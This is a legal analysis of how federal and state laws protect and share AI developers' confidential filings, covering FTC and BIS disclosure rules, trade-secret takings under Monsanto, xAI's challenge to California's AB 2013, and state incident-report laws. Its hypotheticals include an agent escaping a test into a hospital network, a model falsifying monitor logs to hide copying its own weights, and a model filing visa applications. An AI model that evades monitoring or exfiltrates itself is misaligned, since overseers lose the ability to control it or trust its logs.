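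### Requests from Congress

Congress exempted itself from the limits it set on what the FTC may disclose, which leaves a large gap in the FTC's assurances of confidentiality to companies. *When Congress seeks cos nonpublic info from regulators* (2022), a note by the law firm Covington, says that the FTC often depends on voluntary submissions and needs to assure companies that it will keep their secrets.

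The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980) limits the FTC's ability to keep confidential documents from Congress. In 1977 the FTC subpoenaed three manufacturers while investigating the insulation industry. They handed over their ordinary documents but withheld those they said contained trade secrets, and asked the courts for stronger guarantees of confidentiality. The D.C. Circuit refused, holding that the FTC may not deny Congress confidential documents, including trade secrets, and that giving a document to a committee does not make it public for the purposes of section 6(f). It also held that a court may not order the FTC to wait while it warns the company, because the delay would interfere with Congress's power to investigate.

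The court was following its 1976 ruling in *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Circuit), a case to which John Moss, the chairman of a House subcommittee, was a party. A 1978 ruling involving Exxon had added that the FTC should release trade secrets only on a formal request from either House or a committee, so an individual member cannot obtain a developer's training recipe by writing a letter.

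Congress added section 21 to the FTC Act about eleven weeks after the insulation ruling. The section preserved Congress's access but required the FTC to notify a company immediately when someone in Congress formally asks for information the company has marked confidential. Under the FTC's rules, the agency must also tell the committee that the company regards the information as confidential. The company can then ask the committee to keep the documents private, but the committee can refuse. If a member reads a confidential compute figure aloud at a hearing, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects the member from being sued or prosecuted for it.

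### The same questions under the other laws

A developer reporting to BIS or another agency needs to know whether other agencies may see the report, whether Congress may demand it, and whether the government may use it to punish the developer. The main federal laws answer these questions unevenly:

| Law | Other agencies | Congress | Use against the submitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705(d) | Silent; information "shall not be published or disclosed" | Silent | Silent |
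| FTC Act, section 21(b) | Law enforcement agencies, if they certify that the material "will be maintained in confidence" | Nothing in the section "is intended to prevent disclosure to either House of the Congress" | Allowed "for official use in connection with such proceeding" |
| Export Control Reform Act | Officials "shall furnish" relevant information to export enforcement agencies | Information "shall be made available" to a committee on request | No bar; the clause itself covers information from an "enforcement activity" |
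| FOIA | Silent | FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress" | Silent |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS runs export licensing, has a confidentiality clause that covers licence applications, required reports and information from investigations. This information "shall be withheld from public disclosure" unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest. The clause probably covers anything Anthropic gave BIS in June to get the controls on its models lifted. But it restricts only public disclosure, and the Act requires officials across the government to pass on information relevant to enforcing export controls. That duty may extend to the FTC's files, because section 21 leaves in force other laws that authorise disclosure to federal agencies. If an FTC lawyer found evidence in the subpoenaed documents that a developer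 had illegally sent model weights abroad, BIS could argue that it was entitled to that evidence.

The export law gives Congress especially easy access, because either the chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can request the information acting alone. The committee may not reveal what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. This rule binds lawmakers, but the Speech or Debate Clause makes it difficult for a court to enforce.

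Section 705(d) has no rule about Congress, and a dispute in 1975 shows what could happen as a result. Moss's subcommittee subpoenaed reports that exporters had filed about the Arab boycott of Israel. Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to supply them, relying on the export-control clause whose wording closely resembled Section 705(d). The subcommittee voted to hold him in contempt, and he handed over the reports before the end of the year. In 1977 Congress amended the export law to say that it did not authorise withholding information from Congress.

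BIS could cite that amendment to support refusing a committee the January 2024 survey answers, because Congress corrected the export clause but left Section 705(d) alone. Section 705(d) also uses "disclosed", which is broader than the FTC Act's "make public". But courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress gave up its own access without saying so, and Morton backed down even with an Attorney General's opinion supporting him. A determined committee would very probably get the answers. FOIA would not help BIS, because its statement about Congress rules out Exemption 4 as a ground for refusing a committee, though the statement does not affect other grounds, including Section 705(d).

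The D.C. Circuit held in 1979 that an agency does not waive a FOIA exemption by giving a document to Congress. If BIS gave the survey answers to a congressional committee, a journalist therefore could not obtain them under FOIA by arguing that they were no longer secret.

The Paperwork Reduction Act reduces the risk of transfers between agencies. When one agency releases information to another, the penalties for unlawful disclosure that applied to the first agency's staff also apply to the second's. A Defense Department official who leaked a developer's survey answers could therefore face the same penalties as a BIS official. The Act also allows agencies to share what they collect, but only where sharing is not inconsistent with other law. Whether BIS may share the survey answers therefore depends on the meaning of "disclosed" in Section 705(d), which is unsettled.

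None of the four laws in the table bars the government from using a report against the company that filed it. Where a statute has no rule on this, an agency may generally act on information it obtained lawfully. For example, if a developer told BIS in a survey that it had left its model weights unprotected, Section 705(d) would not clearly stop BIS from alerting the FTC.

### Two laws that also restrict use

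Congress has sometimes gone further, mostly to persuade companies to share information about threats to computer systems and infrastructure. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security about the security of systems such as power grids and hospitals. If the company attaches a short statement claiming the Act's protection, the information is exempt from FOIA. If the company also submitted it in good faith, no federal, state or local authority may use it "directly" in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who knowingly discloses the information without authority loses their job and can be imprisoned for up to a year.

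The 2002 Act permits disclosure of the information to Congress and lets prosecutors use it in criminal cases. The criminal exception covers use "in furtherance of an investigation or the prosecution of a criminal act". The FTC could argue that its consumer protection inquiry is "an investigation". The better reading is that "of a criminal act" modifies both "investigation" and "prosecution", since otherwise any civil investigator could get around the ban.

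The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The Act covers a narrower class of information but encourages agencies to share it. The Department of Homeland Security passes the information it receives to other departments, including Defense, Justice and Commerce, in some cases automatically and within moments. The Act's ban on regulatory use extends to "an enforcement action" but protects only a company's "lawful activities", which is a considerable limit. Agencies may also use the information to prevent serious physical or economic harm and to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud and the theft of trade secrets. Officials must withhold the information from the public, but the Act has no general rule against giving it to Congress.

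An example shows the difference between the two laws. Suppose a developer reports that one of its agents escaped from a test environment and entered a hospital's network through a flaw in the hospital's software. The developer also admits in the report that its engineers had switched off a monitor that would have caught the agent. The FTC suspects that the developer misled customers about its safeguards.

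The flaw and the method of attack are cyber threat indicators under the 2015 Act, but the admission about the monitor probably is not. The FTC could therefore use the admission, which is the part of the report that interests it most. The 2002 Act could cover the whole report, because it concerns the security of a hospital. If it did, the FTC could not quote the report in a civil suit, but it could still demand the developer's logs and question the engineers, because the Act expressly allows agencies to obtain the same information by other lawful means. Neither law would protect a routine report of training compute.

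Protection under both laws also depends on how the developer sends the information. The 2002 Act covers only submissions to Homeland Security that the agency did not use legal authority to compel. It has no expiry date, but the 2015 Act will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again.

### Should reports be evidence?

In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded by telling all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional" and demanding that they cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson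 is one of the task force's leaders, and the FTC sent its subpoenas five days after the statement.

Anthropic's report did not start the FTC investigation, which had opened months earlier, and there is no evidence that the report prompted the subpoenas. But a lawyer advising a developer on its next report will notice that one of the officials behind the reporting demand also runs an agency investigating the industry. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A report to the task force would not automatically come under the FTC Act, Section 705(d) or the 2002 Act. Unless the government adds terms, developers would depend largely on FOIA exemptions and the Trade Secrets Act, which do not limit how agencies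 use the information.

This is the best case for restricting use, because often only the developer knows that something went wrong in a test. Aviation has a successful model. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator may not use the reports to punish them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. People in the industry have filed well over a million reports.

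Anonymity protects pilots who report to NASA because each is one of hundreds of thousands. A report about an escaped frontier model would identify its developer almost at once, so a legal limit on the use of reports would have to protect AI developers instead.

However, legal protection does not guarantee that companies will share much. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the 2015 Act's automated system had fallen by 93% in two years, largely because one major contributor had stopped taking part. The drop suggests that restricting how information can be used is not enough by itself, though it is little evidence of whether companies feared punishment.

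Critics of such restrictions fear that companies will report their misconduct to hide it. When Congress passed the 2002 Act, Senator Patrick Leahy called it the most severe weakening of FOIA in that law's history. The concern is particularly serious in consumer protection, where a deception case may depend on what the company knew while it was reassuring the public. A private admission to a regulator could be the best evidence of that. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such an admission about how many times the company had lost control of its agents. If the law had barred the state from using it, the state's case might have been weaker and Californians might have learned less about the risk.

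The effect of a confidentiality law depends on whether it protects the report or the underlying facts. A ban on any use of what the government learns from a report would be dangerous, because a developer could disclose an incident quickly and then argue that every later discovery came from its disclosure. The same problem arises in criminal cases when a witness testifies under immunity. Prosecutors must then show that their evidence came from another source, which can defeat an otherwise strong case. A ban on quoting the report is much safer, because the logs, emails and test results remain available.

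Congress took roughly this approach in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. The law requires companies to report incidents but generally forbids governments to take regulatory action against a company using information they obtained "solely" through its report. A similar rule for AI incidents could exclude reports that are late or knowingly false, and it should not protect crimes. It would reduce developers' incentive to write evasively but would not let them shield their files from investigators. The FTC could still have sent its October demands under such a rule, because they cover records that the companies already held.

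## Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto and xAI's challenge to California: compensation for disclosed trade secrets

Officials can go to prison under Section 705(d) and the Trade Secrets Act for disclosing a company's information, but neither provision entitles the company to compensation. A developer seeking compensation from the federal government has to rely mainly on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

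Most disputes under the Takings Clause are about land, but the clause matters to AI developers because trade secrets are often their only intellectual property. Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that model weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human author that copyright requires, and that patents do not cover abstract ideas such as a new model architecture.

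### Pesticide data under three versions of a law

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is still the Supreme Court's only decision on whether the government must pay for disclosing a trade secret. To sell a pesticide in the United States, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit tests of its effects on health and the environment. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on these data and guarded them closely. It objected to a law that let the EPA publish much of the data and use them to assess a rival's application for a similar product, so that the rival did not have to repeat the tests.

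Congress had changed the rules twice, and the Court gave a separate answer for each period:

| Data submitted | What the pesticide statute provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosing health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A company could mark its trade secrets, and the EPA could not publish them or use them for a rival without consent | Yes, if the data were trade secrets |
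| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish most health, safety and environmental data, and could use data for rivals subject to time limits and payment | No |

The Court first asked whether test data can be property. The Constitution does not create property rights, so the justices looked to the law of Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, which treated trade secrets as property. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, like other property. But the right lasts only as long as the information stays secret, so an owner who discloses it to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the right.

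The Court usually decides whether the government has taken property by weighing the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and its interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations". In Monsanto, it found the last factor strong enough to decide the question alone. This factor depends on whether the company could reasonably count on secrecy, rather than merely hope for it, when it spent its money and handed over the data.

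The Court held that Monsanto could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the statute offered for data it submitted from October 1978 on. Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell pesticides, and the terms served a legitimate public purpose. The Court added that a company that valued its secrets more than access to the American market could choose to sell only abroad.

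From 1972 to 1978, the statute expressly guaranteed confidentiality, and Monsanto was entitled to rely on it. Congress could change the rules for new data, but if the EPA applied the new rules to data submitted in those years, the government might have to pay compensation. In 1975 Congress extended the guarantee to data submitted since January 1970. This did not help Monsanto, because the Court considered only what the company could expect on the day it submitted the data.

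When Monsanto submitted its earliest data, the pesticide statute did not address confidentiality, but the Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for officials to disclose such information without legal authorisation. The Court held that the Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality", because Congress can authorise disclosure later, and a company in a closely regulated industry should have foreseen that it might. The Act also does not stop an agency from using the data internally.

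Justice O'Connor disagreed about the disclosure of the earliest data. She pointed out that the Trade Secrets Act carried criminal penalties, whereas the 1972 guarantee carried none unless an official meant to defraud. The trial judge had also found that the government's policy until 1970 was to keep such data confidential. She saw no reason why Congress could not protect every company's secrets with one general law. Her opinion describes what companies expected more convincingly than the majority's does. But the majority's rule is the law, and under it a developer needs a specific promise of confidentiality. *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a note on AI trade secrets by the law firm Baker Botts, warns that a new federal transparency law could authorise disclosures that the Trade Secrets Act now forbids.

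### What the company gets, and what it cannot get back

Monsanto had persuaded the trial judge to forbid the EPA to use or publish its data. The Supreme Court overturned that decision, holding that a court will not stop a taking if a statute authorises it for a public purpose and the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The Court awarded no compensation itself, and Monsanto would have to bring its claim under the Tucker Act, which lets people sue the United States for money in what is now the Court of Federal Claims.

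Compensation covers only the market value that the secret loses, which comes from the owner's advantage over competitors. If published data show that a pesticide is harmful and customers stop buying it, the manufacturer bears that loss because it was not caused by competitors copying a secret. The same rule would apply to a red-team report. A developer might recover the value of an original testing method that its rivals could now copy, but not the revenue lost when customers left after reading how badly the model had performed.

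Compensation does not restore secrecy. Competitors keep what they have learned, and the developer permanently loses the trade secret. A judge would also find it difficult to value a training method that nobody has ever sold and that might have been out of date within a year or two. If the published document described how the company guards its weights, payment would not help the people a thief might harm with a stolen model. A developer that learns of a planned release in time should therefore try to block it. *Monsanto* does not prevent such a suit where a statute forbids the release, because its rule against injunctions applies only to takings that the law authorises.

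### Three submissions by an AI developer

If the federal government publishes a developer's secret recipe for training data, the developer's chance of compensation depends on the terms under which it gave the government the recipe.

A developer that answered a survey under section 705(d) and requested confidentiality would have a strong claim to compensation if the government disclosed its answer. Like the statute that covered Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978, section 705(d) lets a company request secrecy when it submits information and then forbids disclosure. The developer is in a better position than Monsanto in one respect, because it must answer the survey and gets nothing in return. The government could not easily argue that the developer had accepted the risk of publication in exchange for a benefit. If Congress repealed section 705(d) and BIS then published the developer's training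 recipe, the developer would have much the same claim as Monsanto. A lapse of the Defense Production Act should not weaken a claim over the January 2024 survey, because the company's expectation of confidentiality dates from the day it answered.

However, the developer knew of the national-defence exception when it answered, so it would have a much weaker claim if an official released the recipe on that ground. If BIS instead used methods it had learned from the developer's answers to test a rival's model, the developer could not point to a broken promise, because section 705(d) does not restrict use. The 1972 pesticide law had expressly forbidden that kind of help to competitors. Section 705(d) protects a total compute figure as readily as a training recipe, but the Takings Clause may well not, because the property in *Monsanto* was a trade secret. A claim over a leak by an official acting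 against orders would face another problem, since courts generally require a taking to result from authorised government action.

**A voluntary submission with only an official's assurance** would give the developer a weak claim. Suppose it emails its recipe to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after a staff member says the agency will keep it confidential. The Supreme Court left room for an "express promise", but the promise Monsanto could rely on was in a statute. The government is generally not bound by assurances that an official had no authority to give, so the developer would have to prove that this official had it. It could not fall back on the Trade Secrets Act, for the reason the Court gave in 1984. Nobody compelled the developer to send the recipe, and it could have asked for better terms first. A written agreement signed by someone with authority would considerably improve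 its position and let it sue for breach of contract, which the Tucker Act also covers.

**A filing under a law that provides for publication** would give a developer the weakest claim. Suppose Congress required developers to file their training recipes before releasing a model and required the agency to publish them after 90 days. A developer that filed would be in the same position as Monsanto after September 1978. It would have a better argument if the agency also published recipes it had received earlier under a promise of secrecy.

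Musser reports that scholars disagree about how far governments can rely on this approach. Some think that a company has no claim if the statute never promised secrecy. Others reply that the government may not make a company give up its property as a condition of getting a licence. Monsanto made a similar argument and lost, although the Court emphasised that the pesticide industry had long been regulated. A legislature can therefore reduce the risk of paying compensation by promising less secrecy, but it would probably receive less candid reports.

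### xAI's suit against AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites, rather than submit it to the government. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2024, and it covers systems released since January 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems but has no exemption for trade secrets. It has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

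Elon Musk's company xAI sued the California Attorney General on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief summary the next day. It then asked the federal court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. The company argues that employees sign confidentiality terms and can see this information only if they need it for their work.

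xAI's boldest argument is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, which requires compensation without any weighing of factors. The usual example is the government occupying someone's land. A trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so in xAI's view a law that forces publication takes everything the owner had. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that this argument will succeed, partly because California would destroy the secret rather than acquire it. He knew of no company that had won a per se claim over a trade secret. But a federal appeals court came close to accepting one in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. One of the two judges in the majority accepted essentially this theory, while the other relied on the usual weighing of factors.

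xAI also relies on those factors in the alternative, arguing that it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, about a year before the bill was introduced, and could not have foreseen the disclosure rule. Hattingh replies that no one in a new industry could reasonably assume it would stay unregulated. *Monsanto* supports him only in part, because the federal government had regulated pesticides for nearly 75 years by the time of that case but had barely begun to regulate generative AI in 2023. He concedes that California has a weaker case on systems already released. A developer can decline to offer its next model to Californians, but it cannot undo a decision it made in 2022.

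xAI also argues that California offers no way to compensate it. This is a weaker ground for blocking the law, because owners can generally sue California for compensation after a taking, and under *Monsanto* the possibility of a later suit is a reason to refuse an injunction.

xAI's free-speech argument is that California is forcing it to speak about a subject the state has chosen, so the law must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. It also calls the law too vague to follow. California answers that the summaries are facts about a product that help customers choose between models, which the Attorney General called "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. Courts apply a more lenient test to commercial speech. The state also argues that xAI has not identified a single trade secret that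 it would have to publish.

### The rulings so far

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his order in detail. He first held that xAI was entitled to sue, because it had published only a partial summary and California would not rule out enforcement.

The takings claim failed for lack of detail. xAI had described what AI developers in general do with data, and acknowledged that many of them use overlapping datasets, but it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge did say that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

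The company came closer on its free speech claim. The judge distinguished laws that require a company to report to the government from laws that require it to address the public, and he put AB 2013 in the second group. Laws in that group usually face strict scrutiny unless they regulate commercial speech. He decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, so California needed to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He did not believe xAI's claim that no consumer could use the summaries, but he found too little evidence on whether the law demands more than it needs to. The company therefore had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is not enough for an injunction. He also found the record too thin to call the law vague, and noted that xAI freely used the word "dataset" in its own complaint despite claiming it was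 unclear.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute, which defends free speech, took the state's side. According to Popular AI, the judges heard argument on 18 November, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the case in his court, and the law remains in force.

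### Training information as property

The March order applies the first step of *Monsanto* to AI. Information about training data can be property, but a company has to identify the information and show how it differs from common practice. In 1984 the EPA had conceded that much of Monsanto's data contained or related to trade secrets, so the Supreme Court never had to examine this closely. An AI developer should not expect the same concession. A developer can usually give a court the details in a sealed filing, and one with an original recipe could say much more than xAI did. Even then, a high-level summary may reveal too little to destroy the secret. As Hattingh points out, a company can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how.

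Because xAI failed at that step, the judge did not have to decide whether forced publication is a per se taking or what an AI company could reasonably have expected in 2023. The Ninth Circuit might not decide either question, because it is reviewing only the judge's refusal to suspend the law.

The case also cannot settle what happens when a regulator breaks a promise of secrecy, because California made no such promise and receives no report. A company keeps its property right in a trade secret when it files the secret with a regulator that must keep it confidential. If California required the same summary as a confidential filing, xAI would still own whatever secrets the summary contained and would have little basis for a claim unless the state released them.

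## Reports to state authorities in California, New York and Illinois

California collects confidential filings from AI developers under SB 53, enacted in September 2025. A developer must publish some documents on its website and send others only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and use the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

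None of the three laws requires a developer to report its total training compute or the address of a cluster. The states will therefore learn less about how companies train their models than BIS wanted to know, but more about what goes wrong with those models.

### What SB 53 makes public

*California SB 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA, adds sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 to the state's Business and Professions Code. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including both the original run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

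Under section 22757.12, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with its reasons for the change.

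Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Anyone who knows that SB 53 required the report can infer that training took more than 10^26 operations, but not how many more.

SB 53 has an exemption for trade secrets, unlike AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging. A developer may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Confidential commercial information is not on this list, so a developer cannot redact information merely because it customarily keeps it private. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. It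 does not need anyone's approval to redact, and SB 53 gives no official an express right to read the original.

### What goes only to the Office of Emergency Services

Large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These assessments matter because companies often use their strongest models before releasing them. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Every frontier developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

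The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if its agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

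According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers file both kinds of report through a secure web portal, which the public can also use to report incidents. The portal is an improvement on the emails BIS had planned. Section 22757.13 requires the office to take "all necessary precautions" to limit reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, a security duty with no equivalent in Section 705(d). But SB 53 sets no penalty for an official who neglects this duty or leaks a report. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

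Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees who raise concerns are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The exemption does not require a finding that a report contains a trade secret. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify any limit on public access. The legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident, and did not mention companies' commercial interests.

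The office or the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they do not have to warn the developer or obtain a promise of confidentiality from the recipient. This power does not cover internal-use summaries, which, together with the need-to-know rule, suggests that the office should keep the summaries to itself.

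SB 53 also does not limit how the state may use a report. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's fines, and could use a company's own incident report to argue that the company had broken its published framework.

### How New York and Illinois differ

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. New York amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

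In New York, developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can share their reports more freely than its Californian counterpart. Section 1422 allows it to send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which the section does not list. The office "may consider" the risk to trade secrets but does not have to. But the law expressly keeps a report exempt from New York's public records law after the office shares it.

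Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years under section 1428. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The law's records exemption does not cover these statements. When the office publishes its list of filers, the only information it must leave out is the contact details. A journalist might therefore learn who a private developer's main investors are, unless one of the state's general exemptions applies.

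Section 1429 lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements. Under *Monsanto*, a developer that files after the office announces such a requirement would find it hard to argue that it reasonably expected secrecy.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to report each incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Its rule on onward disclosure closely follows California's. Section 15(f) exempts the reports, and any audit papers that reach the state, from the state's Freedom of Information Act. It also exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30", but Section 30 concerns companies' other legal duties, and the protections for employees are in Section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, but until the legislature corrects it, a requester could argue that an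 employee's report is not exempt.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
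| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Officials may pass on | Incident reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
| Risk to trade secrets | Must "strongly consider" | "May consider" | Must "strongly consider" |
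| State records law | Exempt | Exempt, including copies passed on | Exempt |
| First state report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### One incident in three states

Suppose a frontier developer operates an unreleased model in California, New York and Illinois. On the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying the logs its monitor reads. The model did this during ordinary coding work to hide an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server. Nobody is in immediate danger, but the company concludes that this is a critical safety incident.

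The company must report to New York and to both Illinois recipients by Thursday morning, and to California by 16 March. The first reports may well contain guesses that the company later abandons. All three laws allow it to file an amended report, but none requires the state to destroy the original.

The Illinois Attorney General, the only official who can sue under SB 315, will have the report from the start. New York's office must consider sending it to the New York Attorney General. Any of the three states may also send its copy to the federal government without consulting the other two. If California withheld its copy to protect a trade secret, New York might already have sent the same facts to the federal government.

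A journalist who asked the three states for the report would almost certainly get nothing. Each exemption covers the whole document, so the journalist could not argue that a particular page contains no trade secret, an argument that sometimes works under ordinary state records law. *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets* (Spivack, 2026) describes a labour organisation's request for records about New Flyer, which had a $500 million contract to build buses for Los Angeles. The transport authority was ready to release the records, but New Flyer sued to stop it, claiming trade secrets. After more than 18 months in court, the organisation obtained many of the documents and found that New Flyer had paid many workers no more than $17 an hour early in the contract, although it had promised wages of up to nearly $50. The company later settled a fraud complaint for $7 million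 without admitting wrongdoing.

A journalist would do better to request records other than the developer's report. The exemptions protect reports that developers submit to the designated state offices. They do not expressly cover the state's own emails and memos about those reports, and it is unclear whether they cover an urgent 24-hour warning that a developer gives to the police. The state could still try to withhold these records under its general exemptions.

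A report may be easier to obtain from a federal agency than from the state that shared it, because state exemptions do not bind federal agencies. If New York gave BIS a report, section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would not apply, because BIS would not have obtained the report under section 705. BIS would probably have to rely on FOIA Exemption 4, and a journalist could then dispute whether an account of a model's deception is commercial information.

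California's first public account of the incident would probably come in its January 2028 report, about ten months later. New York's first report is also due in 2028, and Illinois has until 1 January 2029. All three reports must anonymise and aggregate information about incidents and leave out trade secrets. Anonymising incidents will be difficult with so few companies, especially as New York and Illinois will publish lists of large developers, so a cautious office might publish little more than the number of incidents.

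### Do redactions defeat the purpose?

Unlike incident reports, the frameworks are meant to inform the public, so redacting them could do more damage. Hattingh (2025) criticised draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan on this ground in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, published by the legal website Lawfare.

His first concern is with legitimate redactions. If a developer invents an efficient safety test that a competitor could reproduce from the basic idea, it could lawfully remove the entire description, and the public could not judge whether the test was any good. His second concern is that companies will claim trade secret protection too broadly. Almost any valuable secret may qualify, and usually only a court can settle whether it does. A company that wants to hide a passage for some other reason needs only a plausible argument that it is a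 trade secret, because nobody has to check the claim.

Hattingh also thinks the bills could make stricter laws harder to pass later. If states always let trade secrets override the public's interest in safety, developers will have better grounds to argue in Takings Clause claims that they expected secrecy.

He proposed barring developers from redacting a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact information for public safety or national security. They would also have to send their redactions and reasons to the Attorney General, who could challenge the redactions after hearing from the developer and considering other ways to disclose the information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials contest companies' secrecy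 claims.

None of the three states adopted either change, and New York and Illinois moved further from both. The drafts Hattingh examined allowed the Attorneys General of those two states to ask to see an unredacted framework, but the final texts do not.

One reply to Hattingh is that developers write these frameworks themselves and can be vague, since California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A company that could not redact a valuable testing method might describe it in one general sentence. A redaction at least shows readers that something is missing and why. This is a good argument against the public-interest exception but not against review by the Attorney General, which would expose weak claims of secrecy without publishing real secrets.

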